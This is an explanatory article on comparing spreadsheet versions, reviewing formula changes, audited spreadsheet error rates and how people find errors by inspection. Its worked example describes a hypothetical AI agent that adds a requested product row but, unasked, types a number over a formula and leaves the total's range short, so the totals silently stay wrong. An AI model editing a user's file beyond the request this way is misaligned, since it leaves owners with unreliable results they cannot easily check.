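# Spreadsheet comparison and the review of formula changes

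## How spreadsheets calculate and what a comparison has to show

A spreadsheet program, such as Microsoft Excel, Google Sheets or LibreOffice Calc, keeps numbers, text and calculations in a grid of cells and recomputes the calculations when the numbers change. The file is called a workbook, and each grid in it is a worksheet. Spreadsheet comparison means finding the differences between two versions of a workbook, and the review of formula changes is the part that deals with the calculations.

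Workbooks often outlive the task they were built for. *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets* (Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar, 2018) cites an average life of five years and an average of twelve users, so most people who open a workbook are looking at other people's changes. Some of those changes now come from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and edit the workbook themselves.

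Checking such changes is hard because a cell normally displays only the result of its calculation. A cell that shows 150 may contain a formula or just the typed number, so an edit can break a calculation without changing any visible number.

### Cells, formulas and references

A small workbook shows how the parts fit together. It lists four products with their units sold and prices, and calculates revenue and tax in column D.

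| Row | A | B (units) | C (price) | D, as entered | D, as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Product 1 | 10 | 8 | =B2*C2 | 80 |
| 3 | Product 2 | 20 | 6 | =B3*C3 | 120 |
| 4 | Product 3 | 30 | 5 | =B4*C4 | 150 |
| 5 | Product 4 | 40 | 4 | =B5*C5 | 160 |
| 6 | Total | | | =SUM(D2:D5) | 510 |
| 7 | Tax rate | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Tax | | | =D6*D7 | 102 |

The units, prices and tax rate are constants, which somebody typed in and which stay the same until somebody changes them. The other numbers come from formulas. A formula begins with an equals sign and, according to Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel*, can contain functions, references, operators and constants. In =B2*C2, the asterisk is the multiplication operator, and B2 and C2 are references, which name other cells. A reference can also name a range, which is a block of neighbouring cells. D2:D5 is the range from D2 down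 to D5, and the function SUM adds up the numbers in it.

Whoever built this workbook had to type the revenue formula only once, because references are relative by default and adjust when somebody copies the formula. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* uses the same pattern in its example, where =B4*C4 becomes =B5*C5 when copied from D4 to D5. Dollar signs prevent this adjustment, so $D$7 refers to D7 wherever the formula is copied.

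Naming a cell by column letter and row number, as in D6, is A1 notation. Excel also offers R1C1 notation, which numbers both rows and columns and can write a reference by its distance from the formula's own cell. R[-2]C means two rows up in the same column, and RC[-2] means two columns to the left in the same row. The revenue formula in D2 looks like this in the two notations:

- A1: =B2*C2
- R1C1: =RC[-2]*RC[-1]

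The formulas in D2, D3, D4 and D5 all differ in A1 notation but are identical in R1C1 notation, because each one multiplies the cell two columns to the left by the cell one column to the left. Each distinct R1C1 text is one unique formula, however many cells contain it. The example has six formula cells and three unique formulas, for revenue, total and tax. Jansen and colleagues describe a worksheet with eight formulas that all differ in A1 notation but reduce to two unique formulas in R1C1 notation.

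### Recalculation

Formulas can refer to cells that contain other formulas, so results can depend on one another in chains. The tax in D8 depends on the total in D6, which depends on the revenue in D4, which depends on the units in B4. According to Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, which describes the 2013 version, Excel first builds a dependency tree, a record of which cells rely on which others, and uses it to list all formula cells in the order it should compute them. When somebody enters new data, Excel marks as "dirty" every cell that depends on the data, directly or through other cells, and then recalculates the dirty cells in order.

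If the units in B4 go from 30 to 31, Excel marks D4, D6 and D8 for recalculation. Revenue for that product becomes 155, the total becomes 515 and the tax becomes 103. These three are the downstream values of B4. Excel does not recalculate D2, D3 or D5, because nothing they refer to has changed.

By default, Excel recalculates formulas as soon as their inputs change. In very large workbooks, where recalculation is slow, users can switch to manual mode, but the workbook may then display results that don't match its current inputs. Excel also recomputes some functions at every recalculation, including NOW, which returns the current time, and RANDBETWEEN, which returns a random number. Cells that use these functions can differ between two versions of a workbook even if nobody edited them.

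The file stores both the text of each formula and its last calculated result, and the two may no longer match after a program edits the file without running a spreadsheet program. Nous Research distinguishes between reading formulas and reading stored values in its documentation of a spreadsheet skill for its Hermes agent, and supplies a script that recalculates the workbook through LibreOffice. Both versions therefore need to be recalculated before anyone compares their results.

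### Why line-by-line comparison fits badly

Programmers have had good tools for comparing text files since the 1970s. In *Comparing Spreadsheets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Meerkerk (2019) traces them to an algorithm that Hunt and McIlroy published in 1976, which became the starting point for the Unix program diff. The algorithm treats a file as a sequence of lines. It finds the longest sequence of lines that both versions have in common, in the same order, and reports every other line as deleted or added.

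Such a program can find little to compare usefully in a workbook. A modern Excel file is a compressed package of smaller files, and compression obscures which parts of the old and new versions correspond. Unpacking the file only partly solves the problem, because Excel can store the same content in different ways. In Meerkerk's example, when one cell contains the word "hello", Excel may store the word with the worksheet. When ten cells contain it, Excel may move the word to a shared list and put pointers in the worksheet instead, so the stored text changes in ways unrelated to what the user did.

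The larger obstacle is that the grid has two dimensions and a text file has one. If a program writes out a worksheet as text with one line per row, a new row appears as one added line, but a new column alters every line in the file. With one line per column, a new row alters every line instead. A usable comparison therefore needs alignment in both directions, which means matching the rows and columns of the new version to those of the old.

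A worksheet also holds data and calculations in the same grid. A program's source code stays the same when somebody runs it on new data, but changing one price in a worksheet alters that cell and every result calculated from it. Jansen and colleagues conclude that a workbook in which only the data changed should count as unchanged. That makes sense for studying how formulas evolve over the years, but is less suitable for checking an edit, since a wrong tax rate does as much damage as a wrong formula.

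The biggest problem for a text comparison is that the spreadsheet program rewrites formulas automatically. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a worksheet in which C1 adds A1 and B1 and shows 25. When a user inserts a column after column A, the formula moves to D1 and becomes =A1+C1, but it still adds the same two numbers and shows 25. If the user had copied the formula down 1,000 rows, the insertion would have rewritten 1,000 formulas without changing what any of them does. One of the models Jansen and colleagues studied had about 100,000 formulas.

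R1C1 notation reduces this problem but does not remove it. Before the insertion every copy reads =RC[-2]+RC[-1], and afterwards every copy reads =RC[-3]+RC[-1], because one of the two numbers is now a column further away. A comparison of unique formulas would report one change where a comparison in A1 notation reports a thousand. Even that one change should not be reported, but a program can only exclude it by accounting for the new column.

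Meerkerk calls the effect change propagation and names five operations that cause it: inserting or deleting a row, inserting or deleting a column, and renaming a worksheet. On this view, a good comparison shows the user's changes and leaves out those the program made as a result. Text comparison usually needs only two operations, adding a line and deleting one, but Meerkerk counted 112 that a user can perform in Excel and thought the count was probably incomplete.

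### An AI edit to the example workbook

Suppose the owner of the example workbook asks an AI agent to add a fifth product, with 50 units at a price of 2. The agent inserts a new row 6 above the total for the product and enters =B6*C6 for its revenue, which gives 100. The total, the tax rate and the tax move down one row. The agent leaves the total as =SUM(D2:D5). It also replaces the formula in D4 with the number 150, which the owner did not request.

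| Cell after the edit | Contains | Displays | Should contain | Should display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 (revenue, product 3) | 150 | 150 | =B4*C4 | 150 |
| D6 (revenue, new product) | =B6*C6 | 100 | =B6*C6 | 100 |
| D7 (total) | =SUM(D2:D5) | 510 | =SUM(D2:D6) | 610 |
| D8 (tax rate) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D9 (tax) | =D7*D8 | 102 | =D7*D8 | 122 |

The new product is there, and its revenue is correct. The total and the tax still show 510 and 102, the figures the owner remembers. Even the number of formula cells is still six, because the agent added one formula and removed another.

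A total that leaves out rows is a common accident, and people cause it too. Microsoft's *SUM function* explains that a range expands to include a new row only if the row is inserted inside the range. A row inserted just below the last cell is left out, which Microsoft says gives "incomplete results that you might not catch". Hurst (2025), in *Excel, what’s occurrin’ 3*, an article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, shows this happening in a profit-sharing sheet that grew from two partners to four. The four shares of 21 add up to 84, but the sheet shows a total of 42.

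Whether a formula expands to include new data depends on the program and its settings. Better Solutions' *Automatic Expansion* describes cases in which Excel extends a formula to include data added at the end of its range. LibreOffice Calc has an option that expands references when a user inserts rows, and a 2019 mailing-list post, *I know it's odd to ask for Excel help*, describes relying on it to keep a total up to date.

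Excel has background checks that mark suspicious cells with a small triangle, but they would probably mark none in this case. Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* lists a rule for formulas that omit neighbouring cells, and illustrates it with a total that covers only part of its column. Hurst tried the rule and got a warning when the omitted cell held a typed number, but none when it held a formula, as the new D6 does. For the typed 150, the nearest rule on Microsoft's list applies to columns that the user has defined as part of an Excel table, but this example uses a plain range.

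The 150 in D4 is a hard-coded value, a number typed in place of a formula. It is correct for now, since 30 times 5 is 150, but it won't update if B4 or C4 changes. If the price in C4 rises from 5 to 6, revenue for that product should become 180, but D4 will still show 150. With both faults in place, the workbook would still show a total of 510 instead of 640.

Real agents have produced faults like these. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of finance tasks, reports that Anthropic's Claude left inconsistent formulas across ranges that should have been uniform on harder tasks. An agent may even have a reason to enter a result in place of a formula. *SkillSpec* (2026) reproduces a revision to an agent's instructions that told it to write the computed value in most cases, because a program that does not recalculate reads an uncomputed formula as an empty cell.

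References can also go wrong when an agent edits a spreadsheet through program code. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach brittle for small and medium-sized language models, because rows shift and the model has to translate the references itself. For example, the widely used Python library openpyxl does not adjust formulas when a program inserts a row (openpyxl, *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells*). If the agent in the example had used openpyxl and done nothing more, the tax formula would still read =D6*D7 in its new position. It would multiply the new product's revenue by the total and show 51,000. The owner could hardly miss that error, whereas the faults the agent did leave are harder to spot.

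### Source changes, downstream values and missed updates

Someone who reviews this edit must be able to see three things: the source changes, the downstream values and the missed updates.

A source change is a change that a person or an agent made to an input, a formula or the layout. The example has two source changes, the new row with its contents and the number typed into D4. The tax formula also changed from =D6*D7 to =D7*D8, but this is propagation from the new row, and listing it with the source changes would be distracting. The result of a simple comparison of formula texts depends on the notation. In R1C1 notation, the tax formula is the same before and after, but the total, which is unchanged in A1 notation, goes from =SUM(R[-4]C:R[-1]C) to =SUM(R[-5]C:R[-2]C) because it is now one row further from the cells it adds. Since the comparison is wrong for one of the two cells in either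 notation, matching formulas between versions takes more than comparing their texts.

Downstream values show how far an edit reaches. A correct edit would have raised the total from 510 to 610 and the tax from 102 to 122, but neither changed. A display that lists only changed values would show only the new row, and the reviewer would have to notice that the total and the tax were missing. It helps more to show the important results together with the cells they depend on, whether or not they changed, because the reviewer could then see that the total does not depend on D6.

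A missed update is a formula or range that should have changed with the edit but did not, such as the total in the example. Comparison programs look for differences, and a missed update leaves the formula or range as it was. It also falls outside the usual categories of change. Jansen and colleagues cite four that Dou and colleagues used for archived workbooks from the energy company Enron: changes to structure, entered values, formulas and calculated values. To find a missed update, a program needs a rule for what should have changed, for instance that a total covering every product before the edit should cover every product after it. An author may leave a row out of a total on purpose, so the program can point to the cell, but the reviewer has to decide whether it is an error.

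Meerkerk interviewed six spreadsheet users about their trouble with versions. One, a software engineer at a large investment company, described worrying after an edit that they had changed too much by accident or overlooked something. Both worries would be justified with the agent's edit, which changed too much in D4 and overlooked something in D7.

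## How often working spreadsheets contain errors

Ranges that stop short and numbers typed over formulas were familiar errors long before AI agents began editing workbooks. Most of what researchers know about how often such errors occur comes from field audits, which search for errors in workbooks that an organisation already uses. Press articles often summarise these audits as finding that about 90% of spreadsheets contain errors, a figure that counts every workbook with at least one error of any kind. The cell error rate, which is the share of formula cells that contain an error, is usually a few percent or less, and many of those errors change no important result.

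### What auditors count as an error

Raymond Panko and Halverson proposed a widely used classification of spreadsheet errors in 1996. A quantitative error produces a wrong number in the current version of the workbook. A qualitative error is a risky practice that could produce a wrong number later. In the example workbook, the total in D7 is a quantitative error because it shows 510 instead of 610. The 150 typed into D4 is a qualitative error because it is still correct. An auditor who counts only wrong numbers would find one error, and an auditor who counts both kinds would find two. Neither would count the wrong tax in D9, because researchers almost always count an error only in the cell where it arises, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010).

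Panko and Halverson further divided quantitative errors by cause. Mechanical errors are slips, such as pointing to the wrong cell. Logic errors come from choosing the wrong calculation, and omission errors from leaving out something the model needs. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object that an auditor often cannot tell these causes apart because only the finished workbook is visible. For example, the short range in D7 could be a slip or a misunderstanding of how ranges expand. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko–Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, adds that most people who use the classification know it from secondary sources and often mistake a simplified extract for the whole.

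Powell and his co-authors describe their audit of 50 workbooks in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008). They sorted errors into six categories and counted each mistake as one error, no matter how many times it had been copied. They separately counted the cells each mistake affected.

| Category | What it covers | Errors | Cells affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | A number typed inside a formula | 182 | 2,111 |
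| Reference | A formula that refers to the wrong cells | 159 | 1,074 |
| Logic | A formula that uses the wrong calculation | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copy/paste | A formula that somebody copied wrongly | 17 | 206 |
| Omission | A formula that leaves out a factor | 13 | 65 |
| Data input | A wrong input | 6 | 10 |
| Total | | 483 | 4,855 |

The largest category is also the most debatable. A tax formula written as =D6*0.2 gives the right answer until the rate changes, and many auditors would call it poor practice rather than an error. The fault in D4 is different because a typed number replaced the whole formula. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, calls this hardwiring and cites a survey that found it in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Panko says it usually happens because a user doesn't realise that the cell contains a formula.

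### The audits and their results

The earliest audits were quick or narrow. In 1987, Davies and Ikin examined 19 workbooks and found major errors in four (21%) and faults of some kind in 14 (74%), so the error share depends on the definition. Cragg and King reported in 1993 on 20 workbooks from ten companies. A single auditor had spent about two hours on each workbook. Hicks's 1995 audit at the telephone company NYNEX was far more thorough. Teams of three went through each main module of one capital budgeting workbook, with access to its developer, and found 45 errors. The results were off by only 1.2%, but Panko and Ordway (2008) note in *Sarbanes-Oxley* that a small percentage error in that budget would have meant several hundred million dollars.

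The best-known results come from two accounting firms. Coopers & Lybrand examined 23 workbooks, each with more than 150 rows, and reported an error only if it made a final result wrong by at least 5%. KPMG examined 22 workbooks and counted only errors that could affect a decision. Each firm found such errors in 91% of the workbooks it examined.

Butler (2000) reports in *Is this spreadsheet a tax evader?* that officers of HM Customs and Excise, the British customs service, had audited taxpayers' spreadsheets for unpaid tax since 1985. They followed the chain of cells from the inputs to the result, checked the copied formulas, and then examined 14 types of high-risk cell. They could stop early if serious errors seemed unlikely, and they counted only errors large enough to require additional tax. In 1992 Butler reported such errors in 11% of 273 small-business returns. According to Pryor's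 summary, a campaign that began in July 1999 found significant errors in six of seven workbooks (86%). Powell and colleagues' review describes the procedure as the same in both audits, so much of the difference is probably due to how officers selected the seven workbooks.

Clermont and colleagues used software to search three large workbooks from one firm's accounting department, and counted an irregularity as an error if the developer agreed that it was one. They found 1,832 error cells among 60,446 cells, or 3.0%. Only 241 of the errors were quantitative, or 0.4% of all cells.

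Lawrence and Lee (2004) reported on 30 models for financing large projects, the most financially significant ones that Mercer Finance & Risk Consulting had audited in the previous year. These models averaged 2,182 unique formulas each.

Powell and his co-authors wanted to test an audit method that others could repeat. They trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each to audit 50 workbooks from companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and the web. The auditors ran two commercial checking programs on every workbook and then read the formulas they had not yet reviewed. They could not question the developers, so when they were unsure whether a suspicious formula was wrong, they sometimes accepted it. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) describes a second audit without this limitation. Volunteers at five organisations supplied 25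 workbooks, two researchers audited each one independently, and the developer then went through every issue with them.

| Audit | Year | Workbooks | With errors | Cell error rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin | 1987 | 19 | 21% | | Major errors |
| Butler | 1992 | 273 | 11% | | Errors requiring more tax |
| Cragg and King | 1993 | 20 | 25% | | Errors found in about two hours |
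| Hicks | 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors found by a team of three |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 1997 | 23 | 91% | | Final result off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 1997 | 22 | 91% | | Errors that could affect decisions |
| Lukasik | 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2%, 2.5% | Errors found by rebuilding the model |
| Butler | 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors requiring more tax |
| Clermont and colleagues | 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% of all cells | Errors the developer accepted |
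| Lawrence and Lee | 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% of unique formulas | Issues auditors raised on first review |
| Powell and colleagues | 2008 | 50 | 94% | 1.8% | The six categories above |
| Powell and colleagues | 2008 | 25 | 64% | | Errors the developer confirmed |

### Where the 90% comes from

The popular figure goes back to Panko's compilations of these audits. The 2000 compilation covered 367 workbooks. Only 24% had errors, largely because 273 of the workbooks came from the 1992 customs audit. Panko considered most of the older methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors and gave a separate figure for audits from 1997 onwards. Those audits covered 54 workbooks, of which 91% had errors. Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG accounted for 45 of the 54. Panko and Ordway's version begins with Hicks's audit and includes those by Clermont and by Lawrence and Lee. It covers 88 workbooks, of which 94%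 had errors.

MarketWatch's *88% of spreadsheets have errors* credits its figure to a 2008 analysis by Panko. Adding Powell and colleagues' 25 workbooks, 16 of them with errors, to the other 88 workbooks, 83 of them with errors, gives 99 out of 113. That is also 88%, so the figure may have come from this calculation. *Breaking the Cycle of Spreadsheet Hell* (Robinette, 2018) still repeated "close to 90 percent".

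*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports errors in 94% of 85 workbooks, but none of its inspections is more recent than Lawrence and Lee's. Its table includes only inspections that took several days per workbook, and it omits both audits by Powell and his co-authors. Adding those two audits to Panko and Ordway's 88 workbooks gives 146 workbooks with errors out of 163, or 90%. The headline figure is therefore a fair summary of the audits, but they date from about 1995 to 2008 and cover no workbooks edited by AI agents.

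The samples may not represent ordinary workbooks either. Pryor points out that an organisation may send for audit the workbooks it already suspects, which would make the figure too high, or its most important ones, which would make the figure too low because people have taken the most care over them.

### Cell error rates

Panko and Ordway give a weighted average cell error rate of 5.2%, but this depends heavily on one study, by Lawrence and Lee, which supplied 30 of the 43 workbooks. Powell and colleagues explain in their review that Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% is the share of unique formulas that auditors raised an issue about in the first version of a model. Developers then revised the models six times on average before they were complete. Without Lawrence and Lee, the weighted average for the remaining 13 workbooks is about 1.3%.

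Many issues also turn out not to be errors. In Powell and colleagues' second audit, the developers confirmed only 117 of 381 issues as errors. If the same proportion held for Lawrence and Lee's models, their rate would fall from 6.9% to about 2%, although the two teams may have used different standards for raising an issue. Powell and colleagues' rate for the 50 workbooks is 1.8%, or 0.8% under a narrower definition of error.

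Panko argues that one should expect error rates of 1% to 5% from people doing work of this difficulty. In four large collections of software inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code had errors. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, the average cell error rate was 3.9%. The field estimates of 1% to 2% are at the lower end of Panko's range, as one might expect if people correct some errors while using a workbook.

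### From one formula to a whole workbook

Even a low cell error rate can make an error somewhere in a workbook likely. Suppose a workbook has n formulas and each has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that at least one of 100 formulas is wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Panko applies the same reasoning to calculations that pass through a series of cells. With 25 cells, the probability of a wrong final result is 22% if the error rate per cell is 1%, and 72% if it is 5%.

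Copying breaks the assumption of independence. If the revenue formula in D2 is wrong when somebody copies it down the column, every copy is wrong too, and if it is right, the copies are usually right. In a workbook with 2,046 formulas, of which only 87 are unique, the equation makes an error practically certain if every formula is counted, but gives a 58% chance of one if only the unique formulas are. Panko applies the calculation to formulas that are not copies, but warns that copying can also introduce errors. Pryor also counts unique formulas, and gets 78% for 150 of them and 97% for 350.

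The error rate then has to refer to unique formulas as well, but most audits report it for formula cells. The two rates can differ widely. In Powell and colleagues' first audit, each error affected ten cells on average, and a single workbook contained 1,711 of the 4,855 error cells. The number of unique formulas also depends on the program that counts them. For the same 50 workbooks, the median was 105 with one program and 193 with another. At p = 1%, these medians give probabilities of at least one error of 65% and 86%.

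Errors also cluster by author and organisation. In Powell and colleagues' second audit of 25 workbooks, two workbooks from the same organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five from a small consulting company contained none. At the average of 4.7 errors per workbook, fewer than one workbook in 100 would have been free of errors if errors had fallen at random on workbooks of equal size, but nine of the 25 were. Differences in size explain some of this gap, but the equation will still overstate the share of workbooks with errors if it uses one average rate for both careful and careless authors.

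### Errors that change a result

The second audit is also the best evidence on how much errors matter, because the researchers corrected each one and recorded how much the most important dependent cell changed. Of the 117 errors, 47 changed nothing. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Some developers knew that a formula wasn't quite right but left it because the answer was correct. Such an error can still produce a wrong result later, as the 150 in D4 would after a price change.

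The other 70 errors, found in 11 of the 25 workbooks, altered a result. Five more workbooks contained only errors that had no effect on results. Where the researchers could calculate a percentage change, it was below 10% for 47 errors and above 100% for four. The largest error in money terms exceeded $110 million.

At least nine of the 25 workbooks (36%) had an error that changed a result by 5% or more. Coopers & Lybrand reported 91% using a similar threshold. The comparison is rough because many workbooks had hundreds or thousands of final results, and Powell and colleagues had to judge which result mattered most. In 2003, two experienced British auditors, who each audited about three dozen workbooks a year, told Panko that they had never seen a major workbook without errors, but they estimated that about 5% had very serious ones.

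### The dispute over the evidence

Powell and colleagues conclude in their review that the audits do not support a reliable estimate of how common errors are. Three of the seven sources behind the 94% and 5.2% averages are unpublished, and most of the seven include little or no information on how the auditors defined or found errors. Powell and colleagues do not think errors are rare, and no audit has suggested that they are. Panko regards the evidence as compelling because every study has found errors and the rates agree with those for other kinds of mental work.

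Aurigemma and Panko add that Powell and colleagues' first audit may have missed many errors. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook, while audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam typically took 25 to 75 hours for a workbook of moderate size. In software inspection, error detection falls sharply when people read more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. But the median workbook had between 105 and 193 unique formulas, so the pace was probably a problem mainly in the largest ones. The auditors' lack of contact with the developers is a more serious weakness, because an auditor who doesn't know a formula's purpose is unlikely to notice when a tidy, consistent formula calculates the wrong thing.

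In the workshop volume *Software Engineering Methods in Spreadsheets* (Hermans, Paige and Sestoft, 2014), Panko proposes changes to audits that would answer several of the objections on both sides. Several inspectors would independently examine the same workbook after a thorough explanation of its logic. Comparing the errors each one found would indicate how many they had all missed. Researchers would also report the time spent and the seriousness of the errors.

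### Two documented cases

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP grew by an average of −0.1% a year. Herndon, Ash and Pollin obtained the working spreadsheet and reported in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013) that a formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error lowered the published average by 0.3 percentage points. Herndon and colleagues' corrected average was 2.2%, but most of the difference came from excluded years of data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries.

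Comparing versions could have exposed the short range if it had once been correct, or if somebody had added the five countries later. If the countries were added later, the formula might not have changed, and the comparison would have had to show that the new rows lay outside its range, as with D6 in the example. If the range was too short from the start, both versions would have contained the same mistake. A reviewer needed only one version to check whether the range reached the end of the list.

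JPMorgan's error was in a model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. The bank introduced the model in January 2012 for a portfolio of credit derivatives that lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between Excel workbooks. One calculation was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. Since the sum is twice the average, every result was half what it should have been. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would be calculated as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk, which made the portfolio look safer than it was.

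Comparing formulas would have revealed the wrong divisor only if an earlier version had used the average. Comparing results with the previous model's would have shown a lower value at risk, but the trader who wanted the new model believed the old one overstated risk, so a drop would have looked like the intended improvement. Calculating one rate change by hand would have exposed the mistake without any earlier version.

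## How well people find errors by inspection

An auditor can count only the errors the audit uncovers, so nobody knows how many remain in the workbook. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors in a spreadsheet and asking people to find them. Panko counts nine such experiments, in which a total of more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average.

### Inspecting alone

Galletta led two of the earliest experiments. The first, in 1993, tested 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students, who found 56% of the errors on average, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007). In the second, reported in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Four groups worked either on screen or on paper, with either the formulas visible or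 only the resulting numbers. A fifth group received a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

The students found about half of the errors. Students who worked on paper found more than those who worked on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only numbers. The special printout didn't help students find errors either, although it seemed to reduce the number of correct cells they reported as wrong.

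The result for formulas matters because a change view normally displays them. The students may have been able to notice most of the eight errors from the numbers alone, or they may not have read the formulas closely. In the example workbook, a reviewer could never detect the 150 typed into D4 from the numbers alone.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, tried a more thorough method. In code inspection, programmers read a program line by line to look for errors. Panko had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors cell by cell, and took steps to prevent them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors.

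The spreadsheet had about 20 unique formulas, and Panko and Ordway put the inspection time at roughly 45 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about four to seven hours to inspect the median workbook in Powell and colleagues' first audit, more than the 3.25 hours their auditors averaged.

Two later experiments used a larger workbook, with worksheets for payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. Howe and Simkin reported in 2006 that 228 students found 67% of its errors. For *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid adapted the workbook to contain 42 errors. They asked 34 accounting and finance students and 13 professionals, most of them accountants, to correct each error they found. On average, the students corrected 58% of the errors in 36 minutes, and the professionals corrected 72% in 28 minutes.

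### Inspecting in groups

After inspecting alone, Panko's students met in 20 groups of three and went through the spreadsheet again. The groups reported 83% of the errors, and individuals 63%. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. The improvement came entirely from combining the members' lists, so Panko questions whether the meeting is necessary. Bishop and McDaid, whose students never met in groups, combined the results of every possible trio and calculated an average of 81%.

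Panko's groups of three found fewer than 95% of the errors because some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find. They would have been expected to find 95% if all errors were equally hard to find and each person missed 37% of them independently, since all three would then miss only 0.37³, or 5%.

Extra reviewers also help most with these hard errors. If each person has a 30% chance of finding an error, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three people working separately will find it. An error that each person has a 90% chance of finding leaves little room for improvement. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that in Panko's experiment, nearly all of the gain came from the types of error that individuals found most difficult.

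### Which errors people miss

In Panko's experiment, detection rates came close to 90% only for mechanical errors in short formulas, and Panko describes the rates for logic errors, omissions and mechanical errors in long formulas as far lower. The total in the example, =SUM(D2:D5), is a short formula with a wrong range, so a reviewer who checks that cell has a good chance of noticing the error. Omissions are harder to find because there may be no cell to check. If the agent had forgotten to add the fifth product, the owner would have noticed only by remembering the request.

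Bishop and McDaid's results allow a comparison by error type, although their formula category combines wrong ranges with other faults. The second column refers to their version of the workbook.

| Error type | Errors planted | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
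| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

The large difference in clerical errors probably comes from the instructions. Howe and Simkin told their students that there might be spelling mistakes, whereas most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals considered such mistakes irrelevant. Excluding clerical errors, the professionals corrected 77% of the errors and the students 63%.

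The workbook has a cell much like D4 in the example, with the number 235600 typed at the end of a row of projection formulas. In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) do not report how many people corrected it, but their data suggest why reviewers might miss such a number. A program in the workbook recorded which cells each person selected and for how long. People usually checked the first cell in a row or column of copied formulas, but far fewer checked the rest. Professionals showed this drop too, though it was steeper among students. A reviewer with this habit would check D2 in the example but might never select D4. Totals received more attention than other formulas, so a reviewer would be more likely to check D7.

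People often selected a cell that contained an error without finding the error. One formula compared expenses with a limit of 7,000, although a note on the worksheet gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals looked at the formula exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent about 14 seconds on the first visit. The error was corrected by 38% of the professionals and 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number.

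Another formula had two faults. It referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet, and it multiplied the value by four to get a yearly figure, which the correct cell already contained. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it fully. Six others noticed a problem but entered another wrong formula. Four of those six fixed the reference but left the multiplication in place. A reviewer who finds one fault in a changed formula may therefore stop before finding the next.

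### Experienced reviewers and familiar workbooks

Powell and colleagues doubt that these experiments reveal much about professional review, because most participants had no training in finding errors and laboratory spreadsheets are small, while working ones are often large and built by several people over a long time. They would prefer experiments in which business analysts examine workbooks in actual use. Panko has similar doubts about student samples, and argues in Hermans and colleagues' workshop volume that researchers should use errors people really made instead of planting them.

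Students' field of study seems to matter little to how well they find errors. *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010) notes that computing students perform much like accounting and finance students. Practice matters more than field of study. In a 2001 experiment by Teo and Lee-Partridge, people got better at finding errors with practice, especially logic errors and omissions. Instruction has had mixed results. In a 2006 study by Purser and Chadwick, people who were given a classification of error types found more qualitative errors but fewer quantitative ones.

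Evidence on professional experience is also mixed. Bishop and McDaid's professionals did significantly better than the students on formula errors, and Purser and Chadwick's experienced users found far more errors than novices. Reviewers disagree about what Galletta's 1993 experiment showed. Powell and colleagues write that both accounting and spreadsheet expertise helped, but Panko writes that spreadsheet experience only made people faster. Bishop and McDaid point out that Galletta's participants rated their own expertise, which may have hidden a real difference.

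Even experienced spreadsheet developers miss many of the harder errors. In 2004 Anderson tested experienced developers on 14 planted errors. According to Panko, fewer than 40% of them found any given one of the seven hardest errors, and fewer than 10% found any given one of the three hardest. More than 40% missed even the easiest errors, and nobody found all 14. The checking programs Anderson tried caught only 27% of the errors. Aurigemma and Panko also found that two such programs did much worse than human inspectors on 44 spreadsheets containing errors that their developers had actually made, rather than planted ones.

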